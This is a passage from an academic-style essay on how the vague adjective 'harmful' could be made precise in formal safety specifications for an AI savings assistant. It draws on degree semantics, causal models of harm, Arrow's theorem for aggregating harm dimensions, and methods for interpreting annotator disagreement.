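The table below applies four tests to words that a safety specification is likely to contain. A minimum-standard adjective should make the sentence in the third test contradictory, because a shirt cannot be dirtier than a jacket without being dirty. A maximum-standard adjective should make the sentence in the fourth test contradictory, because two glasses cannot both be full if one is fuller. Linguists have published judgments on "safe" and "dangerous" for the first two tests. The other entries are judgments about everyday English, and some speakers may disagree.

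| Word | "slightly …" | "completely …" | "X is more … than Y, but X isn't …" | "Both are …, but X is more so" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | natural | odd | slightly strained | natural |
| dangerous | natural | odd | natural | natural |
| manipulative | natural | natural, but means "very" | natural | natural |
| harmless | odd | natural | hard to judge | odd |
| safe | odd | natural | natural | natural |

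"Dangerous" behaves like "tall" even though its scale has a zero. One can say that cycling is more dangerous than walking without calling cycling dangerous. Rotstein and Winter (2004), in *Total Adjectives vs. Partial Adjectives*, allow for this by fixing "safe" at zero danger in the given context but letting the standard for "dangerous" lie anywhere on the scale. Some things can then be neither safe nor dangerous, such as a bumpy road that is certainly not safe but that a careful driver could cope with. "Manipulative" seems to work like "dangerous".

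"Harmful" is less clear. Many people would accept that coffee is more harmful than water without being harmful, which suggests a relative standard. But "this message isn't harmful, though it does some harm" is close to a contradiction, which suggests a minimum standard. "Harmless" is the best candidate for an absolute adjective, because it appears to mean "doing no harm".

Comparison classes give further evidence. "Tall for a five-year-old" sets a new threshold for "tall", but "straight for a TV antenna" sets no new threshold and mostly suggests that the antenna is not straight. "Harmless for a sales message" similarly suggests that the message does some harm, while "manipulative for a bank reminder" sets a lower threshold for "manipulative". This test doesn't help much with "harmful", because the words after "harmful for" usually name the victim rather than a comparison class.

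In *The Scale Structure of Moral Adjectives*, Faroldi and Soria Ruiz (2017) ran the tests on moral words such as "ethical", "cruel" and "despicable", and found that they don't fit neatly into either the relative or the absolute class. One can say that eating animals is not cruel although it has some degree of cruelty, which suggests that "cruel" is relative. But "a generous act for a miser" sounds odd, and people say "perfectly ethical" and "slightly unethical", which suggests that moral adjectives are absolute. Faroldi and Soria Ruiz conclude that they are probably relative, with a threshold that depends on the values of the person judging rather than on comparison with other acts. They explain "perfectly ethical" as "ethical in every respect", since these adjectives have several dimensions. Sassoon makes the related point in *Tests of scale structure theory in dimensional and multidimensional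 adjectives* that the usual tests need care when an adjective has more than one dimension.

### Are absolute adjectives really absolute?

Rotstein and Winter point out that people can call two towels clean and still say that one is cleaner than the other. If "clean" meant "maximally clean", this would be a contradiction. Kennedy and McNally could reply that this is loose talk, which is how they treat many such cases. For example, people call a large theatre empty when a few seats are taken, which is strictly false but close enough to the truth for their purpose.

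An experiment by Syrett and colleagues, which Siu describes, gives some support to the maximum standard. Adults who were asked for "the long one" of two objects handed over the longer one, even if they had earlier judged that both were long or that neither was. But they found a request for "the full one" unacceptable when two jars were both partly filled. Siu replies that they might have accepted the request if one jar had been nearly full, so the threshold for "full" may also move, though less freely than the threshold for "long".

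Siu's main objection concerns beliefs. "Mary believes that both towels are clean but that the red one is cleaner" can describe a coherent belief. The sentence can mean that Mary considers the towels clean by the speaker's standard or by her own. Siu argues that loose talk can't explain these two readings, and proposes dropping interpretive economy and letting the threshold for "clean" vary.

The same ambiguity affects one option Dalrymple and colleagues considered, which was to forbid advice that a chatbot believes to be harmful. This could mean advice whose degree of harm, by the chatbot's estimate, reaches either the designer's threshold or the chatbot's own. On the second reading, a chatbot with a high enough threshold could send message D and still comply. The specification should therefore use the chatbot's estimate but the designer's threshold.

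### Writing the standard into the specification

If "harmful" has a minimum standard, "always not harmful" becomes

G (d = 0)

and any harm above zero violates it. The attraction is that nobody has to choose among admissible thresholds. But all four of the savings assistant's messages fail, including the modest suggestion in A, which most people would not call harmful. The reminder about Friday's standing order might be all that remains. The range of thresholds from 0.40 to 0.60 in the running example thus already assumes that "harmful" is relative.

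A specification that requires zero harm should state how it rounds, because what counts as zero depends on the level of precision. Kennedy and McNally compare degrees to the marks on a ruler: a line of 11¾ inches can count as reaching the end of a 12-inch ruler marked in half inches, but not of one marked in sixteenths. Similarly, if a specification rounds harm to the nearest tenth, 0.04 counts as zero and 0.06 counts as a violation.

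An engineer can still prove "always harmless" as a conservative substitute for "always not harmful", since whatever does no harm is not harmful. But she should report a failure carefully, because customers who read that message A is "not harmless" may conclude that it is harmful, when it may be neither harmless nor harmful, like the bumpy road. *Negation, polarity and scale structure* describes an experiment by Alexandropoulou and Gotzner in which participants made a similar inference, taking "not clean" to entail "dirty".

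If the standard is relative, the specification must include the comparison class. For a typical relative adjective, Kennedy and McNally say the standard is a norm or average for that class. Suppose the norm is 0.40 for messages from banks and 0.60 for messages from timeshare sellers. B and C are then harmful for bank messages but not for timeshare messages, although their degrees of harm haven't changed.

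Calculating the norm from the assistant's own output would be a mistake. If the assistant sends each of its four messages once, the average degree of harm is 0.525, and C, at 0.55, is above it. If it sends D two more times, the average rises to 0.65 and C falls below it, so the assistant would have made C acceptable by telling more lies. Calculating the norm from a fixed, dated set of messages avoids this problem. If Faroldi and Soria Ruiz's account of moral adjectives also holds for "harmful", whoever writes the specification should state whose values set the threshold, because a comparison class will not determine it.

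### Harm as a shortfall from a default

Computer scientists who define harm in terms of causes face the same choice of a standard in another form. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives a definition with the same structure as the one in the appendix by Dalrymple and colleagues. It starts from a causal model, a set of equations that describe how some variables depend on others, and adds a utility u for each outcome and a default utility, here written u₀. As in the appendix, an event that leads to outcome o does harm only if u(o) < u₀. There must also be an alternative to the event, and a better outcome o′, such that the event rather than the alternative caused o rather than o′.

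To test for causation, one replaces the event with the alternative and checks whether the outcome changes. One may also hold some other facts as they actually were, which handles cases where something else was about to cause the same damage. In one example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. He would have died anyway, so simply comparing what happened with what would have happened implies that the heart attack did him no harm. But the cannonball did not kill him. If one holds that fact fixed and removes the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

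Harm is strict if it also meets a third condition, that the alternative would not actually have led to something even worse. Suppose a self-driving car swerves into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car. The driver, Bob, ends up with a utility of 0.5, compared with 0 for the collision and 1 for no injury. If the car's only options were to swerve or do nothing, it harmed him but not strictly. Bob objects that the car could have alerted him and that he would then have avoided both obstacles. If he is right and this option is added to the model, the harm is strict. A verifier's result can therefore depend on which alternatives the engineer included in the world model.

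To measure the amount of harm, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, use

harm = max(0, min(u₀, u(o′)) − u(o))

and take the alternative that gives the largest result. They illustrate it with a restaurant bill of $100. A tip has a utility of one hundredth for each dollar, and since 20% is customary, the default is 0.20. Alice has only $5 in cash and no other way to tip. If she gives all of it, she does the waiter no harm, because she had nothing better to offer. If she gives $1, the harm is min(0.20, 0.05) − 0.01 = 0.04. Had she been carrying $30 and given $5, it would have been min(0.20, 0.30) − 0.05 = 0.15. Any tip of $20 or more does no harm, although the waiter would prefer $30. In European countries where waiters do not expect tips, a default of 0 seems reasonable, and none of these tips would then be harmful.

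In degree semantics, this gives "harmful" a minimum standard, since any shortfall counts. Context now determines the default, which is the point of zero harm. In the first section's example, the message that left a customer at 0.50 caused a harm of 0.10 relative to the default of 0.60. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default and regard this flexibility as an advantage. They suggest, for example, that people who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain may be using different defaults.

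Changing the default can change which of two options is worse. Beckers and colleagues compare a medication that keeps a patient stable, with a utility of 0.5, with an operation that either cures her (utility 1) or kills her (utility 0). Suppose the risk of death is 10%. If the default is full health, the medication has an expected harm of 0.5 and the operation 0.1. If she has become used to the medication and the default is 0.5, the medication does no harm and the operation has an expected harm of 0.05. People who disagree about the default may therefore rank the options differently, and no choice of threshold would reconcile them, because moving a threshold never changes the ranking.

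The default can also be an interval, in which case outcomes below it are harms, outcomes above it are benefits and outcomes inside it are neither. The interval has two sharp ends, so it doesn't represent borderline cases. Deciding whether an event caused harm is computationally intractable in general, but Beckers and colleagues expect the models that matter in practice to be small enough for a program to check every possibility.

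### Comparing with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm against a default action instead of a default utility. If ā is the default action, the expected harm of an action a is

E[max(0, U(ā) − U(a))]

where the two utilities belong to the same person in the same circumstances, so that one person's gain cannot cancel another's loss. They prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between a and ā.

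Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, while Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but they say that doctors prefer Treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it. If the default action is no treatment, Treatment 1 does no harm, while Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of the 20% it kills would have survived untreated.

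Beckers and colleagues get different figures from the same example because they consider every alternative and take recovery as the default. On their analysis, Treatment 1 harms the 16% of patients who die under it but would have recovered under Treatment 2. If the effects are independent, as they assume, the same method implies that withholding treatment harms 46% of patients, because half die without it and 92% of those would have recovered under at least one treatment.

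| Option | Recovery rate | Harmed, Richens and colleagues | Harmed, Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 20% |

Beckers and colleagues object that if harm is measured against a default action, the default itself can never be harmful, so a hospital that treats nobody by default does no harm. They add that a doctor who follows the guidelines may harm a patient with a rare allergy, even when following them is the default. But it is strange to say that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients when it leaves no one worse off than the disease would have.

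Richens and colleagues can partly answer the first objection, because they tell an agent to maximise utility minus λ times harm, where λ expresses its aversion to harm, rather than simply to minimise harm. Treatment 2 then scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so the agent prefers to treat if λ is below 3. But this answer doesn't work for a specification that consists only of "never harmful", because it has no utility term to outweigh the harm. Ammann's proposed bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing raises the same concern. If sending nothing is the default action, a savings assistant that stays silent while a customer pays a fraudster counts as doing no harm.

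A default action is easier to specify, since the verifier can run the world model with the assistant switched off. A default utility can count silence as harmful, but someone must judge what customers are entitled to expect. For the savings assistant, whose silence could cost customers money, the default utility seems worth the extra work. Either way, a message that leaves a customer one cent worse off than the default can count as harmful. A designer who finds this too strict can permit harm up to some small amount, but that amount is another threshold that needs justification.

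## Combining several kinds of harm into one degree

A message from the savings assistant can harm a customer in several ways at once. It can cost her money, upset her, or rush her into a decision she would have liked to think over. Anthropic assesses its AI models for physical, psychological, economic and societal harm and for harm to individual autonomy, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic's New AI Harm Framework Invites Risk Nuance to Today's Models*. Definitions that measure harm against a default start from a single utility for each outcome, and each of the assistant's messages has a single degree of harm, so someone has to combine the different kinds of harm first. Which of two messages is worse can depend on how they combine them.

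Suppose message B asks for a much larger sum than C and so costs customers more, while C's false deadline upsets them more and leaves them less time to think. Each message gets a score from 0 to 1 for each kind of harm.

| Message | Financial loss | Distress | Loss of considered choice | Total, equal weights | Total, weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
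| C | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The degrees of 0.45 and 0.55 in the running example are the plain averages of these scores. If financial loss counts three times as much as each of the other dimensions, B's degree becomes 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.63 and C's becomes 0.45, so B now scores higher than C.

With a threshold of 0.50, someone who weights the dimensions equally judges C harmful but not B, while someone who puts money first judges B harmful but not C. The earlier check for a shared scale shows that they cannot be applying different thresholds to the same scale. But they agree on what kinds of harm there are, so their dispute is narrower than one about what manipulation is.

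### Aggregation functions and vague comparatives

An adjective is multidimensional if whether it applies depends on several underlying dimensions. "Healthy" and "democratic" are examples, and "harmful" is clearly another. D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, extend degree semantics to such words by adding aggregation functions. Applied to "harmful", their semantics works as follows:

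1. The context supplies the relevant dimensions and, for each dimension i, a value function vᵢ that gives higher numbers to more harmful messages.
2. An aggregation function α takes the whole list v = (v₁, …, vₙ) and returns one overall ranking of the messages.
3. Relative to α, "x is at least as harmful as y" is true if and only if x ranks at least as high as y in that ranking.
4. Relative to α, "x is harmful" is true if and only if x ranks at least as high as some object that sets the standard.

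Several aggregation functions may be admissible in a context. A sentence is determinately true if it is true on all of them, and determinately false if it is false on all of them. If both weightings in the table are admissible, "C is more harmful than B" is neither, so the comparative itself is vague. Standard degree semantics doesn't allow for this, because it gives each thing one degree on one scale. "Harmful" has two sources of vagueness, the standard and the aggregation.

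D'Ambrosio and Hedden support this with a sorites argument about health. Bill has excellent muscles and joints but a mediocre heart. They compare him with a long row of possible Suzys, all with somewhat worse muscles and joints than Bill and each with a slightly healthier heart than the one before. The first Suzy is less healthy than Bill and the last is at least as healthy, but no single step seems to make the difference.

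An older approach, due to Hans Kamp and others, derives the comparative from the plain adjective. On this approach, B is at least as harmful as C only if every precisification that makes C harmful also makes B harmful. If one precisification counts only B as harmful and another counts only C, neither message is at least as harmful as the other. D'Ambrosio and Hedden's semantics is compatible with both this result and the view that one message must be at least as harmful as the other, although it may be indeterminate which. They are more sympathetic to the second view.

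The difference would matter for an instruction such as "send the least harmful message available". If every admissible ranking is complete, some message always satisfies the instruction, even if it is unclear which one. If B and C are the only messages available and they are incomparable, neither is the least harmful, so the assistant cannot comply.

### Arrow's theorem with dimensions in place of voters

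The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining voters' rankings satisfies a short list of plausible conditions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden put dimensions in place of voters. For messages and harm, the conditions are:

- Ordinal scales without comparability: only the order of the messages on each dimension matters. The sizes of the gaps don't, and nobody can compare a loss with an amount of distress.
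- Weak ordering: the overall ranking is complete and transitive, so it compares every pair of messages, and if x is at least as harmful as y and y as z, then x is at least as harmful as z.
- Unrestricted domain: the method works for every possible combination of scores.
- Weak Pareto: a message that is worse on every dimension is worse overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of two messages depends only on how those two score.
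- Non-dictatorship: there is no dimension such that a message that is worse on it is always worse overall.

With three or more messages and at least two dimensions, no aggregation function satisfies all six conditions. If they all applied to "harmful", a message could be harmful in some respect but never harmful overall. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find it hard to believe that most multidimensional adjectives work this way, since people use them successfully all the time. They conclude that at least one condition must be rejected.

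Majority rule shows how the conditions conflict. Suppose the assistant could also send a message announcing a transfer that will go ahead unless the customer objects. This message scores 0.50 for financial loss, 0.20 for distress and 0.80 for loss of considered choice. C is worse than B on two of the three dimensions (distress and choice), B is worse than the new message on two (loss and distress), and the new message is worse than C on two (loss and choice). Majority rule therefore ranks the messages in a circle, with each one more harmful than one of the others and less harmful than the other.

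Such circles turn up in practice. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark that measures language models' accuracy and efficiency on 57 subjects, treating each metric as a voter. On 51 of the subjects, it found three metrics and three models that formed a circle. Averaging each model's ranks avoids circles but violates independence. On one subject, adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 other models, reversed the order of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5. Such reversals occurred on 44 subjects. If a bank ranked its assistant's messages by each kind of harm and averaged the ranks, adding one message could reverse the order of two others, and any proof that relied on that order would fail.

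Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether the data have a structure that makes majority rule safe, which amounts to giving up unrestricted domain. One such structure is single-peakedness, which holds if the models can be lined up so that each metric ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. In 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tried, it held for all 57 subjects. It fails for the three messages above because each is the least harmful on one dimension, whereas in a single-peaked line-up of three, the middle message is never the least harmful. A verifier can run this check on a fixed stock of messages, but has to repeat it whenever the bank adds one.

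### Ways out of the theorem

D'Ambrosio and Hedden think the most promising options are to give up weak ordering or to give up the restriction to ordinal scales without comparability. Someone who gives up transitivity, which weak ordering requires, can accept majority rule even though it can rank options in a circle. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that, with only ordinal information, majority rule is the only rule that treats all options alike, treats all voters alike, and lets any shift in one voter's ranking break a tie. But we treat voters alike out of fairness, which we don't owe to dimensions of harm, and financial loss may matter more than distress.

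Giving up completeness allows us to use the Strong Pareto Rule, under which x is at least as harmful as y only if x is at least as harmful on every dimension. This rule never yields a contestable comparison, but it leaves B and C unranked, along with most pairs of messages that differ in more than one way. D'Ambrosio and Hedden doubt that ordinary comparatives leave so many pairs unranked.

The remaining way out is to assume richer scales. In the original setting of social choice, Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, likewise consider richer and more comparable information the most promising escape. If one can compare a step on the distress scale with a step on the scale of financial loss, a weighted sum satisfies all the other conditions:

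d(x) = w₁v₁(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x)

If the scales have meaningful zeros but no common unit, and no score is negative, one can instead multiply the scores, after raising each to a power that expresses its weight. This may suit "large", since an object with no width has no volume, but it suits "harmful" badly, because a zero on any one scale makes the whole product zero. A message that took all of a customer's savings without upsetting her would score zero for distress and therefore zero for harm overall.

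None of this determines how much weight each kind of harm gets. D'Ambrosio and Hedden conclude that richer scales prevent a multidimensional adjective from being incoherent but still leave uncountably many admissible functions for aggregating its dimensions, so its comparative is vague.

Grinsell (2017), in *Semantic Indecision*, goes further and treats conflicts between dimensions as the source of vagueness in general. In a sorites argument, each item seems no different from its neighbour, yet the first and last clearly differ, so "no different from" is not transitive. Grinsell argues that Arrow's theorem explains this, because one way to satisfy Arrow's other conditions is to let indifference be non-transitive. D'Ambrosio and Hedden reply that this argument conflates two relations. The relation in Arrow's theorem corresponds to "exactly as harmful as", which is transitive, while the one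 in the sorites argument is closer to "not noticeably different in harm from", which is not transitive because people cannot detect very small differences. Their reply seems right, and the running example supports it, since every message has a single degree of harm once the bank fixes the weights, but it is still unclear where on that scale "harmful" begins.

### Dimensions on different types of scale

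Scores between 0 and 1 can look alike even when they come from different kinds of measurement. The bank can measure financial loss in euros, a ratio scale on which zero means no loss and €200 is twice €100. Distress might be measured with a questionnaire that gives an interval scale, on which equal steps mean equal differences but the zero is arbitrary, as with degrees Celsius. For loss of considered choice, judges may only be able to say which of two messages leaves a customer less room to think, which gives an ordinal scale.

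Any numbers in the right order represent an ordinal scale equally well. C's score of 0.75 for loss of considered choice could just as well be 0.35, which is still above B's 0.15. But C's average would then fall to about 0.42, below B's 0.45. An average of the three scores therefore depends on a choice of numbers that the judges' answers don't support.

Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, ask whether one can combine such dimensions at all. Treating them all as ordinal throws information away, and turning ranks into numbers, for instance by counting how many messages rank lower, is arbitrary. A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya is more discouraging still. She divides the dimensions into groups, each with its own type of scale and with no comparisons between groups. She keeps unrestricted domain, weak Pareto, independence and a complete, transitive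 ranking, and adds three conditions:

- Pareto indifference: messages with equal scores on every dimension are equally harmful.
- Continuity: tiny changes in the scores cannot overturn a verdict that one message is more harmful than another.
- Informational invariance: rescaling each group separately, in any way its type of scale allows, never changes the ranking.

It follows that one group settles the whole ranking and the others never count, even to break ties.

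The reasoning is easiest to follow with two dimensions, money and distress. Suppose one message changes neither for a customer, so it scores zero on both. Another costs her one unit of money and reduces her distress by one unit. Suppose the second ranks as more harmful. This ranking must stay the same if we divide all money scores by a thousand and multiply all distress scores by a thousand. So a message that costs her a thousandth of a unit and reduces her distress by a thousand units also ranks as more harmful than the first. Money therefore determines the ranking however small the amount. Distress cannot even break ties in money, because the smallest change in money could then reverse the ranking, which continuity forbids. If the second message had ranked as less harmful, distress would have determined the ranking in the same way. The two messages cannot tie either, because the tie would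 have to survive every rescaling, including those that make the second message worse than it was on both dimensions.

Asking many people doesn't remove the problem. In *Intradimensional Single-Peakedness and the Multidimensional Arrow Problem*, List (2002) lets each member of a group rank the options separately on each dimension. Even if the members' rankings are single-peaked within every dimension, any method that satisfies weak Pareto and independence makes one dimension dominant. If everyone ranks one option above another on that dimension, the group must do so overall, regardless of the rankings on the other dimensions. A panel of customers could agree almost perfectly about which messages cost more, which are more upsetting and which are more rushed, and any such method of combining the three rankings would still give one of them precedence. *Multidimensional welfare aggregation* (2004)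 attributes this dominance to a lack of comparability across dimensions, and shows that a range of methods becomes available once both people and dimensions are comparable enough.

Hedden and Nebel consider several replies to Khmelnitskaya. One is to drop continuity, which allows one dimension to take priority while the others break ties. But if financial loss takes priority, losing one extra cent outweighs any amount of distress. They also doubt that dimensions can be compared directly, since it seems meaningless to ask whether a person knows more than she enjoys herself.

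Their own answer is to reject informational invariance, because it treats two different changes as one. If all the numbers for length double, the objects may have become twice as long, or someone may have switched from inches to half-inches. A change of units should not affect a ranking, but a real change may. So they replace bare numbers with quantities that carry units, such as 5 kg. The bank could then rule that €500 of loss counts as much as a rise of two points on the distress questionnaire. If it later records losses in cents, it writes 50,000 instead of 500, and no verdict changes. For an ordinal dimension, the bank has to assign a number to each level and state that the assignment is its own decision.

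This shows that a sensible rule is possible, but not which rule is correct. Hedden and Nebel allow that the correct rule may be indeterminate. The specification should state the exchange rates with their units, because a critic can dispute "€500 for two points" much more easily than a weight of 0.4.

### Checking a whole range of weights

Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyAnalyst*, built a moderation system that adds up harms in this way. Language models list the people whom an answer to a user's prompt might affect, the actions that might harm or benefit them, and the effects of each action. The harmfulness score is the sum, over all these effects, of

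γ · W(action) · W(likelihood) · W(extent) · W(immediacy)

where each W is a weight and γ discounts benefits and delayed effects. The system has 28 adjustable parameters, 16 of them weights for categories of harmful action. Li and colleagues fitted them to 250 harmful and 250 benign prompts, and the system then classified prompts better on average than the existing systems they compared it with.

The fitted weights are easy to inspect, and some are surprising. Defamation received the highest weight of any category, above harm to children, while unlikely effects received almost none. These weights best reproduced the labels on 500 prompts, but they are not a considered judgment that defamation is worse than harming a child. Li and colleagues also allow a community or regulator to set the weights directly, though the people setting them may agree only on a range.

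Suppose the bank's staff agree that each of the three weights lies between 0.2 and 0.6 and that they sum to 1, so no dimension counts more than three times as much as another. There are infinitely many such weightings, but they form a triangle, and a verifier needs to check only its three corners.

| Weights (loss, distress, choice) | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 0.39 | 0.57 |
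| (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.33 | 0.63 |

To see why, write any permitted weighting as wᵢ = 0.2 + 0.4λᵢ. The λs are then non-negative and sum to 1, so the weighting is a mixture of the three corners in proportions λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃. Since a weighted sum is linear in its weights, the total for any message is the same mixture of its three corner totals. A mixture of three numbers always lies between the smallest and the largest, so B ranges from 0.33 to 0.63 and C from 0.45 to 0.63.

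Whether B counts as harmful depends more on the weights than on the threshold. B is harmful at every admissible threshold (0.40 to 0.60) with the weights in the first row of the table, but at none with those in the last row. Changing the weights also changes the order of B and C, which changing the threshold alone cannot do.

The same three checks can compare two messages when applied to the difference between their totals. A version of B with an alarming first line raises distress to 0.80, but it also makes customers a little more careful, so loss of considered choice falls to 0.10. Its total exceeds B's at all three corners, by 0.09, 0.29 and 0.07, so it is determinately more harmful than B, although the Strong Pareto Rule would leave the two unranked.

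The method still needs few checks when there are more dimensions. If the weights have a common minimum and no other limit that matters, there are as many corners as dimensions, so 16 checks would cover the category weights in *SafetyAnalyst* while its other parameters stay fixed. Tighter upper limits add corners. For example, capping each of the bank's three weights at 0.5 turns the triangle into a hexagon.

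### Sums, maxima and separate limits

The worst case over the bank's range has a simple formula:

worst total = 0.2 × (sum of the scores) + 0.4 × (highest score)

For B this gives 0.27 + 0.36 = 0.63. If the staff could not agree on any minimum weight, the first term would vanish and the worst total would be the highest score alone. Taking the maximum over dimensions is thus what remains of a weighted sum when nothing is known about the weights. (Fuzzy logicians also take maxima, to compute the truth of "A or B", but they combine degrees of truth rather than degrees of harm.)

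A third option is to give each dimension its own limit and never add anything up. In temporal logic, with a limit tᵢ for each dimension, the specification becomes

G (v₁ < t₁ ∧ v₂ < t₂ ∧ v₃ < t₃)

To compare the options, let message A score 0.40, 0.10 and 0.10, and add a message that scores 0.55 on every dimension.

| Rule for passing | A | B | C | 0.55 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average below 0.50 | passes | passes | fails | fails |
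| Weighted sum below 0.50 for every weighting in the range | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Highest score below 0.60 | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| Loss below 0.60, distress below 0.65, loss of choice below 0.80 | passes | fails | passes | passes |

B passes under the average because its low scores for distress and loss of choice offset a very large financial loss. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects to such unlimited compensation, arguing, for example, that much more convenient entertainment does not automatically make up for ruining a community's health. The maximum, by contrast, misses harm that is moderate on every dimension. Separate limits have the same weakness, and here they also pass C, which is close to two of its three limits.

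The rules also differ in how far they assume that dimensions can be compared. A weighted sum requires comparing steps on one dimension with steps on another. The maximum requires comparing levels, such as judging that 0.90 for financial loss is worse than 0.75 for loss of choice. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) credits the economist Amartya Sen with showing that even limited comparisons of this sort, between people's levels of welfare, make more rules available. Separate limits require no comparison between dimensions, so if the bank changes its distress questionnaire, it only has to convert the distress limit to the new scale.

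Separate limits also have some support in language. Sassoon has proposed that someone is healthy if she meets the standard on every dimension of health, and sick if she meets the standard for sickness on at least one. "Harmful" resembles "sick", because a message that ruins a customer is harmful even if it is polite. So a message must stay below the limit on every dimension to count as not harmful. D'Ambrosio and Hedden object that the "at least one" rule gives absurd comparatives, because x would count as at least as sick as y if the two tied on one dimension and y were worse on all the others. But "always not harmful" uses only the plain adjective, not the comparative, so the objection doesn't affect a specification that never has to rank messages.

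Not aggregating is therefore better when the specification is a plain prohibition and nobody can defend an exchange rate between the dimensions. If moderate harms may accumulate, the bank can keep the separate limits and also require the weighted sum to stay below 0.50 for every weighting in the range. Of the four messages in the table, only A passes both tests. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* recommends a similar combination that allows adding up gains and losses only above agreed minimum levels.

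Separate limits give no guidance when every option breaks one of them. Suppose a customer is about to pay a fraudster, and only a warning frightening enough to exceed the limit on distress would stop her. Silence would exceed the limit on financial loss, if the specification counts losses that the assistant could have prevented. List points out that deciding each dimension separately avoids Arrow's problem but is impossible when a single choice settles several dimensions at once, as it does here. The assistant then needs either weights or an order of priority. List considers such an order defensible if the decision-makers agree on it, and most customers would probably accept being frightened if it saved their money.

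## Using annotator disagreement to locate borderline cases

Weights and limits give each message a degree of harm, but they don't determine which thresholds are admissible. In the running example, the range from 0.40 to 0.60 was an assumption. Since "harmful" means what speakers use it to mean, the obvious evidence for where the thresholds lie is what speakers call harmful. AI developers already collect many such judgments, and annotators often disagree. Some disputed items are borderline cases, but others are disputed because someone misread the question.

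### How people label harm

Developers typically label data for harm by showing each item, such as a chatbot's reply, to a few people, asking them whether it is harmful, and keeping the majority's answer. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) say in *DICES Dataset* that most such tasks use only three to five raters per item. For one part of their dataset, they had 123 people in the United States each rate the same 350 conversations.

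In every conversation, someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political content and breaches of policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, the researchers recorded that rater's verdict as "unsafe", much like the "at least one" rule that Sassoon proposed for "sick". They removed 19 raters for low-quality work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 produced 36,400 verdicts, of which just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

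Safety experts also labelled each conversation, and their label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of conversations. Only the experts chose "unsafe" in 30%, and only the crowd did in 4%, or about 14 conversations. By the earlier check for a shared scale, a lower threshold among the experts could explain the 30% but not the 4%. The experts' training could also explain much of the gap, since they write the guidelines for raters. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to distinguish sincere differences of belief from noise.

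### What each cause of disagreement predicts

Two raters may disagree about message B because one made a mistake, because they guessed differently about a missing fact (such as whether the customer has other savings), because they have different values, or because B is a borderline case. Only the last kind of disagreement shows where the boundary of "harmful" is unclear. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, also sorts disagreements by source. Its categories are errors, cases in which several answers are correct, disagreements that follow from an earlier one, and disagreements that fit none of these. Borderline cases would probably fall into the last category, along with differences of values.

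Four additions to an ordinary labelling task help to separate the causes:

1. Ask the same people to rate some messages again after a few weeks, and include some messages whose classification is obvious.
2. Ask for a graded rating or a comparison as well as a yes or no.
3. Compare the answers of different groups of raters.
4. Supply the missing facts and ask again.

| Cause | Repeat ratings | Graded ratings | Groups of raters | Added facts |
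|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | change even on obvious cases | scattered | no stable pattern | little effect |
| Missing context | stable if each rater repeats the same guess | clusters, one for each guess | may differ in what they guess | disagreement shrinks |
| Different values | stable | raters order the messages differently | often differ, if the groups reflect the values | disagreement remains |
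| Borderline case | change mainly near the rater's own threshold | similar order, middling scores | may differ in threshold | disagreement remains |

These are tendencies, and one message can show several of them at once. The prediction for repeat ratings of borderline cases follows from a simple model. Paul Égré, in *Vague judgment*, proposes that people represent magnitudes with some noise and compare them with a personal criterion. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and rater i has the threshold tᵢ, the probability that she calls message x harmful is

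p = Φ((d(x) − tᵢ) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If she rates the message twice, independently, her answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). For example, a rater with a threshold of 0.50 and a σ of 0.05 calls B harmful 16% of the time and C 84% of the time. She changes her answer on each of them 27% of the time, and practically never on A or D. A careless rater who ticks the wrong box 5% of the time changes her answer on A and D too, about one time in ten.

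Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, build a similar distinction into a statistical model. In its basic form, the label that rater i gives item j on occasion t is

Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

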